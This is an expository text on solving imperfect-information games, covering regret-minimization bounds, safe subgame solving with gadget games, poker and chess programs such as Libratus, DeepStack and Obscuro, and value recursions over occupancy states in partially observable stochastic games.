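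With perfect recall, no information set appears in this sum more than once. *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) explains that the information sets that follow two different successors of I can't overlap, because the player remembers which successor they passed through. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) gives a game without perfect recall in which the method leaves high regret.

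The second part bounds the regret at a single information set with A actions. Let R⁺ be the list of positive parts of the total regrets, and let r be the list of regrets added in the current iteration. The regrets in r average to zero under the player's action probabilities, and regret matching makes those probabilities proportional to R⁺, so the products of corresponding entries of R⁺ and r sum to zero. The sum of the squares of R⁺ therefore grows by at most the sum of the squares of r in each iteration. Each entry of r is at most Δ in absolute value, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. After T iterations, the sum of the squares of R⁺ is at most T · A · Δ², so no total regret exceeds Δ√(A · T).

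We divide by T and add up the information sets. A player with N information sets and at most A actions at each has an average regret of at most

Δ · N · √A / √T.

In three-card poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2, so Δ = 4, and each player has N = 6 information sets with A = 2 actions. The bound is about 34/√T per player. By the inequality from the learning proof,

minmax value − maxmin value ≤ 68/√T.

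As T grows, the right side goes to zero, so the two values are equal. The proof is constructive because it produces strategies as close to optimal as desired. After a million iterations, the bound guarantees that each player's average strategy is within 0.068 chips of optimal.

To average a player's strategies over the iterations, Zinkevich and colleagues weight each iteration's probabilities at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching it in that iteration. This is the same as averaging the realization weights. An unweighted average could wrongly give a strategy like the one that, with the Queen, bets half the time and otherwise calls half the time.

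### Larger poker games

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to limit hold'em after grouping similar cards. In their largest version, they divided every earlier group into ten smaller ones at each of the four betting rounds. This abstraction reduced about 3.19 · 10^14 information sets to 57 million. In each iteration, they drew one deal at random and updated only the information sets that this deal could reach.

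After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best response within the simplified game gained only 0.0022 small bets per hand, where a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 0.75 small bets per hand. The gain was far below the general bound, which, with tens of millions of information sets per player, is still about a thousand times the whole range of payoffs after two billion iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues state that for poker they can prove a much tighter bound that does not depend on how finely the cards are grouped.

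The small gap applies only to the simplified game. In real hold'em, an opponent can distinguish hands that the abstraction treats as the same, and may find a better response. Merging information sets can also change the value of the game, so a strategy that is optimal in the abstraction may not be optimal in the full game.

A later variant, CFR+, converges faster in practice, and researchers used it to solve limit hold'em almost exactly, without merging hands. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) corrects an error in the proof of the bound for CFR+ and recovers the original result. In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets. The version used in computer competitions has about 6 · 10^161 information sets (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*), so no computer can store a strategy with a separate entry for each.

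## The inspection game with a hidden record

With a public record, the two-day inspection game is worth 1/3 to the violator. With a hidden record, the violator does not see at the end of day one whether the inspector has used the inspection. The other rules and payoffs stay the same. The violator can no longer react to the record, so only three plans remain.

| Violator \ Inspector | Inspect on day 1 | Inspect on day 2 | Never inspect |
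|---|---|---|---|
| Violate on day 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violate on day 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Never violate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows and columns are matching pennies, so choosing each day with probability 1/2 is optimal for both players, and the value of the whole game is 0.

### Day two without a value of its own

Backward induction would start with day two. Suppose the violator waited on day one, and let q be the probability that the inspector used the inspection that day. An inspector who still has the inspection uses it on day two. Violating on day two therefore has a payoff of 1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q, for an average of 2q − 1. Staying idle has a payoff of 0.

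| q | Violate on day 2 | Stay idle | Better of the two | With a public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is an average of the two fixed day-two values from the public game, 1 if the inspection has been used and 0 if it remains. Without the record, the value of day two depends on q, which the inspector chooses on day one.

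We could try to insert the value for the inspector's optimal probability, q = 1/2. It is 0, and the day-one table becomes

| Violator \ Inspector | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

This matrix gives the correct value, 0, but wrong strategies. In the matrix, the inspector can hold the violator to 0 by inspecting on day one with any probability from 1/2 to 1. In the actual game, if the inspector always inspects on day one, the violator waits, violates on day two and gets 1.

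The same problem affects the violator's strategy. At q = 1/2, violating on day two and staying idle both give the violator 0, so never violating is a best reply on day two. Violating on day one with probability 1/2 is part of an optimal strategy for the whole game. Suppose the violator does this and never violates on day two. An inspector who always inspects on day one then catches the violator half the time and loses nothing the other half, so this strategy's security level is −1/2.

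| Probability of violating on day 2 after waiting | Inspect on day 1 | Inspect on day 2 | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are best replies on day two if q = 1/2, but only the last is optimal in the whole game. The right choice also depends on the violator's behaviour on day one. If the violator acts on day one with probability 1/3, the optimal probability of acting on day two, given no violation on day one, is 1/2, because the total probability of violating must be the same for both days.

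### An opponent who may deviate earlier

Staying idle on day two is a best reply only as long as q stays at 1/2. The inspector can raise q to 1 by always inspecting on day one, and the violator can't react because it doesn't see the change. The prospect of a violation on day two keeps the inspector from doing this, even though violating gains the violator nothing at q = 1/2. If the violator could see q, staying idle at 1/2 would be harmless, because the violator could start violating as soon as q rose. A recursion over distributions of histories uses this idea by treating q itself as the state of the game.

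*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution of the later part of a game locally consistent, and globally consistent if it also belongs to an optimal strategy for the whole game. For example, suppose player 1 chooses first in rock-paper-scissors and hides the choice. If player 1 picks each option with probability 1/3, always answering with rock is locally consistent for player 2, because it gets 0 on average and no other answer does better. It is not globally consistent, because player 1 can switch to paper and win every time.

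Small errors in the assumed probabilities can make this worse. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which player 1 gets 1 for two heads, 2 for two tails and 0 otherwise. Both players should show heads with probability 2/3, and the value of the game is 2/3. If player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads slightly more often than that, player 1's only best reply is to always show heads. Player 2 can then always show tails, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.

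### Coin Toss

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) study the problem in a game they call Coin Toss. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then chooses Sell or Play. Sell is worth 1/2 to player 1 after heads and −1/2 after tails. After Play, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 gets −1 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 may also forfeit, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and is never a good choice.

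If player 2 guesses heads with probability h and tails otherwise, Play is worth 1 − 2h to player 1 after heads and 2h − 1 after tails.

| h | Player 1's best choice after heads | Player 1's best choice after tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play, 1 | Sell, −1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | either, 1/2 | either, −1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Sell, 1/2 | Play, 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | Sell, 1/2 | Play, 1 | 3/4 |

Player 1 can guarantee 0 by always choosing Sell, so the value is 0 and h = 1/4 is optimal. If the two payoffs for Sell are swapped, so that it is worth −1/2 after heads and 1/2 after tails, the optimal h becomes 3/4, although the payoffs after Play are the same. Player 2's optimal strategy therefore depends on what player 1 could have received by selling, even though player 2 guesses only if player 1 did not sell.

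This matters for programs that play large games, which often compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and then improve it during play for the part they have reached. That part, called a subgame, must include every position that either player cannot tell apart from one already in it, so the Play subgame contains both heads and tails.

In Brown and Sandholm's example, player 1's blueprint chooses Play with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Player 2's blueprint guesses heads with probability 1/2, guesses tails with probability 1/4 and forfeits with probability 1/4. Against player 2's blueprint, Play is worth 0 to player 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Player 1's best response is to sell after heads and play after tails, for an average of 1/2. The exploitability of a strategy is the distance between its security level and the value of the game.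 For player 2's blueprint, the exploitability is 1/2.

Solving the subgame on the assumption that player 1 followed the blueprint can make player 2's strategy worse than the blueprint, so this method is known as unsafe subgame solving. Under that assumption, the coin shows heads with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5 after Play, so player 2 should always guess heads. But player 1 can respond by choosing Play only after tails, and then gets 3/4 on average.

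### Re-solving with a gadget

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found the first method with a guarantee. It doesn't assume anything about the opponent's earlier play. Instead, it records what the opponent could get against the old strategy and makes sure that the new one never offers more. For a player who wants to replace a strategy in a subgame, the steps are:

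1. For each information set in which the opponent may enter the subgame, store the opponent's best payoff against the old strategy from there on.
2. Build a new game, called a gadget game, that starts with a chance move. It selects a position at the start of the subgame with a probability proportional to the contributions of chance and the player's own earlier choices. The opponent's earlier choices do not count.
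3. Let the opponent, who knows his or her own information set, either take the stored payoff and stop or play on in the subgame.
4. Solve the gadget game and use the player's part of the solution in the subgame.

In the hidden-record game, suppose the violator acts on day one with probability 1/2 and otherwise acts on day two. If the violator waits, the violator's payoff is 1 if the inspection has been used and −1 if the inspector still has it. The violator stores these two payoffs and forgets the plan for day two. In the gadget game, chance decides with equal probability whether the inspection has been used, and the inspector either accepts the stored payoff for that case or plays on.

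Suppose the violator acts on day two with probability r. If the game is played on, the violator's payoff is r when the inspection is gone and −r when it is left. The inspector picks whichever option gives the violator less, so the violator gets r if the inspection is gone and −1 if it is left. The average is (r − 1)/2, which is highest at r = 1. The gadget game thus recovers the forgotten plan, while the assumption q = 1/2 would have allowed any r.

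In general, the opponent can always get at least the stored payoffs in the gadget game by taking them. The player can hold the opponent to these payoffs by using the old strategy. In a solution, playing on from any information set is therefore worth no more to the opponent than the stored payoff there.

This is enough to ensure that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. We can compute the opponent's best response by working backward from the end. No information set at the start of the subgame is worth more to the opponent than before, and nothing outside the subgame has changed. The value of each earlier information set is the best payoff the opponent can get from it, so it has not risen either. By induction, this holds back to the first move.

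The guarantee weakens only gradually if the calculations are inexact. Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability increases by at most (N − 1) · ε + δ. Here N is the number of information sets the opponent has at the start of the subgame, ε bounds the error in the original strategy, and δ is the exploitability of the new strategy in the gadget game.

They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They took an almost exact solution, deleted its second round and re-solved it. Exploitability approached 0 as the number of iterations grew, whereas with unsafe solving it approached 0.080 chips per hand. They also started from a poor strategy, which treated some different hands as the same and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving the second round without this simplification lowered exploitability to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe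 solving gave 0.39. Unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more against the original strategy, which it assumes the opponent plays, but did much worse against an opponent who adapts.

The same idea saves memory. Burch and colleagues' algorithm CFR-D stores a strategy only for the early part of a game, called the trunk. In every iteration, it solves the subgames for the current trunk strategy, keeps the payoffs at the start of each subgame and discards the subgame strategies. A player can re-solve a subgame when needed. For limit hold'em, this would need less than 16 gigabytes instead of more than 200 terabytes, but would take far more computing time.

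### Margins and gifts

Re-solving protects player 2 but is not guaranteed to improve player 2's strategy. In Coin Toss, the stored payoffs for player 1 are 0 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Any strategy that guesses heads with probability at least 1/2 and tails with probability at least 1/4 keeps player 1 from exceeding them. The blueprint does this too, even though it forfeits a quarter of the time.

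Maxmargin refinement, published in 2016 by Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and others, selects a better solution. The margin of an information set is the stored payoff minus what the opponent can get there against the new strategy. The method maximizes the smallest margin. To do this, it lets the opponent choose the information set at the start of the gadget game and subtracts the stored payoff from every payoff that follows. Schmid describes it as a way to refine a strategy near the end of a game, when the remaining part is small enough to solve.

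If player 2 never forfeits in Coin Toss, the margins are 2h − 1 for heads and 3/2 − 2h for tails. Both equal 1/4 at h = 5/8. Player 1's best response then earns 3/8, compared with 1/2 against the blueprint. Maxmargin never increases exploitability, and strictly reduces it if every best response of the opponent enters the subgame through information sets with positive margins.

The result is still far from the optimum of h = 1/4, because maxmargin ignores the option to sell. Against the blueprint, player 1 gets 1/2 from Sell after seeing heads and only 0 from Play, so choosing Play would lose 1/2. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds the gift to the stored payoff. Player 2 can then let Play be worth up to 1/2 after heads, and so can guess tails more often.

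If Sell ends the game, the margins are now 2h − 1/2 and 3/2 − 2h, which are equal at h = 1/2. Player 1's best response earns 1/4. Repeating the step with the new strategy as the blueprint gives h = 3/8, then 5/16, and player 1's payoff halves each time.

| Player 2's strategy after Play | Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Player 1's best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
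| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after Play, a public chance move leads with equal probability to one of two identical subgames, and that the gift after heads is again 1/2. Player 2 could raise the payoff for heads by 1 in one subgame, since player 1 reaches it only half the time. If player 2 did this in both, Play would be worth 1 after heads and player 1 would no longer sell. Raising the payoff by 1/2 in both is safe. Brown and Sandholm also use lower bounds on the gifts, because solving the Sell subgame could make selling less attractive than the blueprint suggests. They prove that, with these precautions, maxmargin with gifts is no more exploitable than the earlier safe methods.

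Another option is to store estimates of the payoffs under optimal play instead of comparing with the blueprint. In Coin Toss these payoffs are 1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails, and with them the gadget game's only solution is the optimal one. If the game has no private actions and no estimate is off by more than Δ, maxmargin comes within 2Δ of the best strategy that changes only the subgames. A simplified game can give good estimates even when its strategies are poor. In a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, a simplified game 0.02% of the size gave an estimate of 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand for player 2's expected winnings, when the correct figure was about 37. But player 1's strategy from the same simplified game could be beaten by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

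The next table shows exploitabilities, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, from Brown and Sandholm's results for a larger version of this game. The blueprints sort nearly 1.3 million situations per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
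| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimates, gifts and allowance for errors | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with coarse blueprints, but with the finest one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. Using estimates worked far better than the safe methods when the blueprint was coarse, but worse when it was fine. The method in the last row treats the stored payoffs as uncertain, so that player 2 does not sacrifice a large gain in one information set to avoid a tiny loss in another.

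### Nested solving and Libratus

In no-limit poker, a blueprint can include only a few bet sizes, and an opponent may bet some other amount. Programs used to treat a bet of $101 as if it were $100. Nested solving adds the actual bet, solves the subgame that follows it and adds the result to the blueprint. It repeats this whenever the opponent chooses another missing size. The stored payoffs are usually estimates, because the blueprint has no strategy for the new bet. There is therefore no strict guarantee, and the loss depends on how accurate the estimates are.

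Brown and Sandholm tested this by removing one of three bet sizes from a player's strategy. The player was exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the old rounding method, and by 119 with nested maxmargin solving and gifts.

Their program Libratus played the start of each hand from a blueprint and used nested solving from the third of the four betting rounds onward. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four top specialists over 20 days. The specialists split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

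### Continual re-solving and DeepStack

Re-solving begins with a strategy for the whole game, but for no-limit hold'em this strategy is too large to store. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, showed how a program can do without it. Their program DeepStack re-solves every time it has to act, uses the result for a single action and throws it away. Between actions it keeps only two lists. One is its own range, the probability with which it would hold each hand given its actions so far. The other has a payoff for each hand that the opponent might hold. These lists change as follows:

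- After its own action, DeepStack takes the opponent's payoffs from its latest solution and updates its range with Bayes' rule.
- After a new public card, it takes the payoffs that the latest solution gives for that card and removes hands that have become impossible.
- After an opponent's action, it changes neither list.

The last rule works because the stored payoffs don't have to be exact. For each hand, the stored payoff must be at least what the opponent can still get and at most what they could have got by leaving the path to this situation earlier. DeepStack never needs to estimate the opponent's range from their actual play or round an unexpected bet.

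At the start of a hand, solving to the end would still take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead a limited distance and uses neural networks to estimate the payoffs from there. The networks take the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges as input, and return a payoff for each hand of each player. A chess program can estimate the value of a position with one number, but in poker this would repeat the mistake of replacing day two with 0. The ranges correspond to q in the inspection game and change in every iteration of the solver, so DeepStack has to run the networks again each time. The team trained the networks on 10 million random situations with four public cards and one million with three.

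Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability is less than

k₁ · ε + k₂ / √T

if the estimates have an error below ε and each solution uses T iterations of counterfactual regret minimization. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. But the program that played against people considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. This reduced a re-solved game from up to 10^17 decision points to about 10^7, which one graphics card could handle in under five seconds. It also voided the guarantee.

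In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin. Earlier programs that used a complete strategy for a simplified game had serious weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues cite tests in which four of them could be beaten by more than three big blinds per game, four times what a player loses by always folding.

### Fog of War chess

A gadget game covers the whole subgame, so it must include every position that the players' common knowledge does not rule out. This set can be larger than the set of positions that player 1 thinks possible, because player 2 may think others possible, player 1 may have to consider what player 2 would do in those, and so on. In two-player hold'em, the set contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. Zhang and Sandholm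 (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, estimate that the set can have 10^18 positions in that game.

Their program Obscuro stops this chain early. It lists all positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It then drops any position from its previous search if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. It solves the remaining game with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization and extends the game tree where the current strategies lead. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.

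Obscuro uses both kinds of gadget game. If its current strategy holds the opponent to the stored payoffs everywhere, it switches to maxmargin to gain more. Otherwise, it re-solves. Neither gives a guarantee here, since one of the omitted positions may matter. Zhang and Sandholm cite a counterexample for an earlier version of their method in which solving makes the strategy worse. They add that exploitability is hard to compare because Obscuro's old and new strategies do not cover the whole game.

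The program nevertheless plays better than people. It scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. In a 20-game match with the player then ranked first in the world on chess.com, it won 16 and lost 4. The standard version, which randomizes among at most three moves and only when its strategy passes a safety check, also scored 70.2% against a copy that could randomize more freely.

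### Stratego and search with neural networks

Stratego has even more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained the program Ataraxos by self-play for one week on 16 graphics processors, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. They trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

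Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements from this second network and plays out its candidate moves, using its own strategy for both sides. In its match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it used 1,000 of these simulations, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.26 seconds per move. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

Ataraxos doesn't use a gadget game. Like unsafe solving, it makes an assumption about how the opponent has played, in this case that the opponent has played like Ataraxos itself. But it shifts its strategy only slightly towards the moves with higher estimated values, so a wrong assumption can do only limited harm. In the hidden-record game, both options on day two are worth 0 at q = 1/2, so the violator would keep the optimal probabilities, whereas solving day two from scratch could replace them with any others.

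A program can also reach this level by learning alone. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Kubicek and colleagues brought the gadget game back for neural networks. They add a small temporary network that decides for the opponent whether to take the stored payoff or play on, so the program never has to list all positions of the subgame. They also study a simpler safeguard, a penalty with strength η for moving away from the blueprint. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε and no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, solving a whole game with this penalty gives an exploitability of at most

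ε + M · √(4ε/η).

With M = 1, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.21. This bound may not hold for the whole game if a program solves only a subgame this way, using fixed beliefs about earlier play.

In three games small enough to measure exploitability, every method improved weak blueprints, and the gadget game improved them most. The gadget game made the strongest blueprints slightly worse in two of the games. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that noisy estimates and too little training time caused this, since the guarantee applies only to an exact solution. In Battleship, one of the larger games tested, search won more than 80% of games against an opponent that had the same computing time but did not search. In the larger games, the gadget game and the unsafe method both did better than the single small step that Ataraxos uses, and the unsafe method often did best.

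These matches measure success against one particular opponent. For games as large as Battleship or Stratego, nobody can compute the exploitability exactly.

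## Games with hidden states

In the inspection game with a hidden record, the value of day two depends on the probability q that the inspector used the inspection on day one, so backward induction cannot assign day two a single number. It works again if we treat such probabilities as the state of the game. Delage and colleagues do this for a large class of games with private information, and prove that the minimum and maximum can be swapped one round at a time. The resulting equation gives the value of the game, but not always a strategy that guarantees it.

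### Stochastic games with private signals

In Shapley's stochastic games, both players see the current state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each player sees only a private signal about it. The game has finitely many states, actions and signals, and it lasts for H rounds. Chance draws the first state s from a known distribution. Each round then has three steps:

1. The players simultaneously choose actions a1 and a2.
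2. Player 1 receives the payoff r(s, a1, a2) from player 2.
3. Chance selects the next state s′ and the signals z1 and z2 with probability P(s′, z1, z2 | s, a1, a2). Player 1 sees only z1, and player 2 sees only z2.

The players learn about the state, the payoffs and each other's actions only through these signals. The hidden-record game has this form. Its states are "inspection left", "inspection used" and "game over", and its signals carry no information. In poker, the state consists of the cards and the bets, and each player's signals show the bets and that player's own cards.

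A player's private history is the list of that player's own actions and signals so far. The game is finite and has perfect recall, since the players remember their histories, so von Neumann's and Kuhn's theorems give it a value over behaviour strategies. The sequence form can compute this value, but it handles all rounds at once, whereas a recursion like Shapley's would handle them one by one.

### Occupancy states

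A recursion needs a state that determines both the expected payoff of the current round and what can follow. Player 1's private history is not enough, because the payoff also depends on what player 2 has seen and will do. The two players' histories together determine the probabilities of what comes next, but they aren't a suitable state either, because player 1 doesn't know player 2's history and must choose the same action whichever history player 2 has.

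The occupancy state σ is the probability distribution over pairs of private histories (θ1, θ2) that the strategies used so far produce. Let a decision rule be the part of a behaviour strategy that covers one round, and let β1(a1 | θ1) be the probability that player 1 chooses a1 after the history θ1. If the players use the decision rules β1 and β2, the next occupancy state is

σ′(θ1 a1 z1, θ2 a2 z2) = σ(θ1, θ2) · β1(a1 | θ1) · β2(a2 | θ2) · P(z1, z2 | θ1, θ2, a1, a2).

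The last factor is the probability of the two signals, averaged over the states that are possible after both histories. It depends only on the rules of the game, not on the strategies. We write T(σ, β1, β2) for the next occupancy state and r(σ, β1, β2) for the expected payoff of the round. Chance affects which histories the players end up with but not the distribution over histories, so T(σ, β1, β2) is certain once σ and the decision rules are fixed.

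In the hidden-record game, suppose the violator acts on day one with probability p and the inspector inspects with probability q. The occupancy state on day two is then:

| Violator's history | Inspector's history | Probability | If p = 1/3 and q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | Inspect | pq | 1/6 |
| Violate | Don't inspect | p(1 − q) | 1/6 |
| Wait | Inspect | (1 − p)q | 1/3 |
| Wait | Don't inspect | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1/3 |

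Occupancy states grow quickly with the number of rounds. A player with four actions and three signals in each round has 12 possible histories after one round and 1,728 after three. If both players have that many, the occupancy state after three rounds contains almost three million probabilities.

### The recursion for the hidden record

Let V_t(σ) be the value of the game from round t on if the occupancy state is σ. The rounds run from 0 to H − 1, and V_H is 0. Delage and colleagues prove that

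V_t(σ) = max over β1 of min over β2 of [ r(σ, β1, β2) + V_{t+1}(T(σ, β1, β2)) ].

For the hidden-record game, we begin with day two. For a violator who waited, it is worth the larger of 0 and 2q − 1, as in the previous section. The probability of having waited is 1 − p, so the day-two value is

(1 − p) · max(0, 2q − 1).

On day one the violator's expected payoff is p(1 − q) − pq = p(1 − 2q). The recursion then asks for the max min of

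Q(p, q) = p(1 − 2q) + (1 − p) · max(0, 2q − 1).

| p | q = 0 | q = 1/4 | q = 1/2 | q = 3/4 | q = 1 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Largest** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | |

If the violator chooses first, any p up to 1/2 guarantees them 0, and a larger p guarantees only 1 − 2p. If the inspector chooses first, the violator gets |1 − 2q|, which has its minimum, 0, at q = 1/2. Both orders give 0, the value we found from the table of complete plans.

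Day one is no longer a matrix game. Q is linear in p, but as a function of q it has a kink at 1/2, where the violator's best choice on day two changes. Averaging the columns for q = 0 and q = 1 would therefore give the wrong payoff for q = 1/2.

### Exchanging minimum and maximum at one occupancy state

The proof of the recursion first has to show that V_t(σ) is well defined. This requires the remaining rounds, starting from σ, to have equal maxmin and minmax values when both players choose behaviour strategies for those rounds and their earlier play is fixed.

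As in three-card poker, the payoff is linear in mixed strategies but not in behaviour strategies, so the proof uses mixed ones. These strategies must be compatible with σ, meaning they agree with what the players have done so far. To construct them, we take a mixed strategy for the earlier rounds that leads to σ. The player may divide the probability of each earlier plan among all the ways of continuing it, but may not move probability from one earlier plan to another.

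In the hidden-record game, the violator has already put probability p on "violate on day 1". The remaining 1 − p is divided between "violate on day 2", with some probability w, and "never violate". Likewise, the inspector has put q on "inspect on day 1" and can put any probability y from 0 to 1 − q on "inspect on day 2". A violation on day two fails only if the inspector inspects that day, so the payoff of day two is

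w(1 − 2y), with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 − p and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 − q.

This is linear in w and in y. The exchange now takes three steps:

1. Replace behaviour strategies with compatible mixed strategies. Delage and colleagues extend Kuhn's theorem to show that the two sets are equivalent from σ on.
2. Exchange max and min over the compatible mixed strategies. These sets are closed, bounded and convex, and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so the minimax theorem applies.
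3. Return to behaviour strategies by the same extension of Kuhn's theorem.

For day two, both orders give (1 − p) · max(0, 2q − 1), as before.

### Exchanging minimum and maximum between rounds

In the recursion, player 1 chooses a decision rule for this round, then player 2 does, then player 1 chooses a continuation and player 2 replies to it. In the original game, each player chooses a decision rule and a continuation together. Delage and colleagues exchange max and min twice to show that both orders give the same value.

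The payoff of the whole hidden-record game is p(1 − 2q) + w(1 − 2y), so we can follow each step:

| Order of choices | How it follows from the line above | Violator's choices | Inspector's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| max p, min q, max w, min y | the recursion | | |
| max p, min q, min y, max w | exchange | w up to 1 − p, with p fixed | y up to 1 − q, with q fixed |
| max p, min (q, y), max w | combine the two minima | | |
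| max p, max w, min (q, y) | exchange | w up to 1 − p, with p fixed | all q and y with q + y ≤ 1 |
| max (p, w), min (q, y) | combine the two maxima | | |

The last line is the maxmin value of the table with three plans for each player.

The two exchanges range over different sets. In the second line, both players have fixed their decision rules for day one and compare only continuations, so the exchange is at the single occupancy state that p and q produce. In the fourth line, only the violator's decision rule is fixed, and the inspector chooses a plan for both days. In a general game, player 1's set in the fourth line contains the mixed strategies compatible with σ and β1, and player 2's set contains all those compatible with σ. The minimax theorem still applies because it does not require the two sets to have the same form.

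If we start from the min max of a single round and exchange the players' roles, we get the same value. The minimum and maximum over the two decision rules of one round can therefore also be swapped.

### Why the value does not come with a strategy

The exchanges preserve the value but not the choices that lead to it. In the recursion the violator chooses w after the inspector has chosen q. At q = 1/2 every w is then optimal, as the previous section showed. In the fourth line of the table, the violator chooses w before the inspector chooses q and y. For fixed p and w, the worst case for the violator is

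p + w − 2 · max(p, w) = −|p − w|,

and the only w that guarantees 0 is w = p. This is the rule that the probability of violating must be the same on both days. The recursion finds the right range for p and the right value, but loses this rule.

A violator who followed the recursion literally would have to see q and react to it. Earlier work on these games made a similar assumption. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) and *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020), which presents an early version of the theory, both treat the players as if they observed each other's decision rules. Delage and colleagues drop this assumption. They argue that it is harmless when players cooperate but not when they are opponents, who try to deceive each other. In their proof,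 the occupancy state is used for calculations before the game starts, and neither player ever observes it.

Sometimes the recursion does reveal an optimal strategy. Suppose that after day one the violator gets a tip about whether the inspector has used the inspection, and that the tip is correct with probability c, between 1/2 and 1. The violator's history now includes the tip, and the day-two value becomes

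(1 − p) · [ max(0, q + c − 1) + max(0, q − c) ].

The first term is for the tip "used" and the second is for the tip "left". With c = 1/2 the tip gives no information, and we get the formula for the hidden record. With c = 1 we get (1 − p)q, the formula for the public record. In both orders, the recursion gives the value (2c − 1)/3, with p = 1/3 and q = (2 − c)/3.

| Accuracy of the tip, c | Inspector's q | Value |
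|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If c is above 1/2, the violator's only best reply on day two is to violate after the tip "used" and stay idle after "left". An optimal strategy must be a best reply to the inspector's optimal strategy on every day that play reaches, so when there is only one best reply, the recursion cannot pick the wrong one. If the tip is worthless, all replies are equally good, and the recursion can again pick the wrong one.

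### The shape of the value

V_t is defined for infinitely many occupancy states, so a computer can't tabulate it. Wiggers and colleagues found a property that makes approximation possible. They split σ into two parts:

σ(θ1, θ2) = m1(θ1) · c1(θ2 | θ1).

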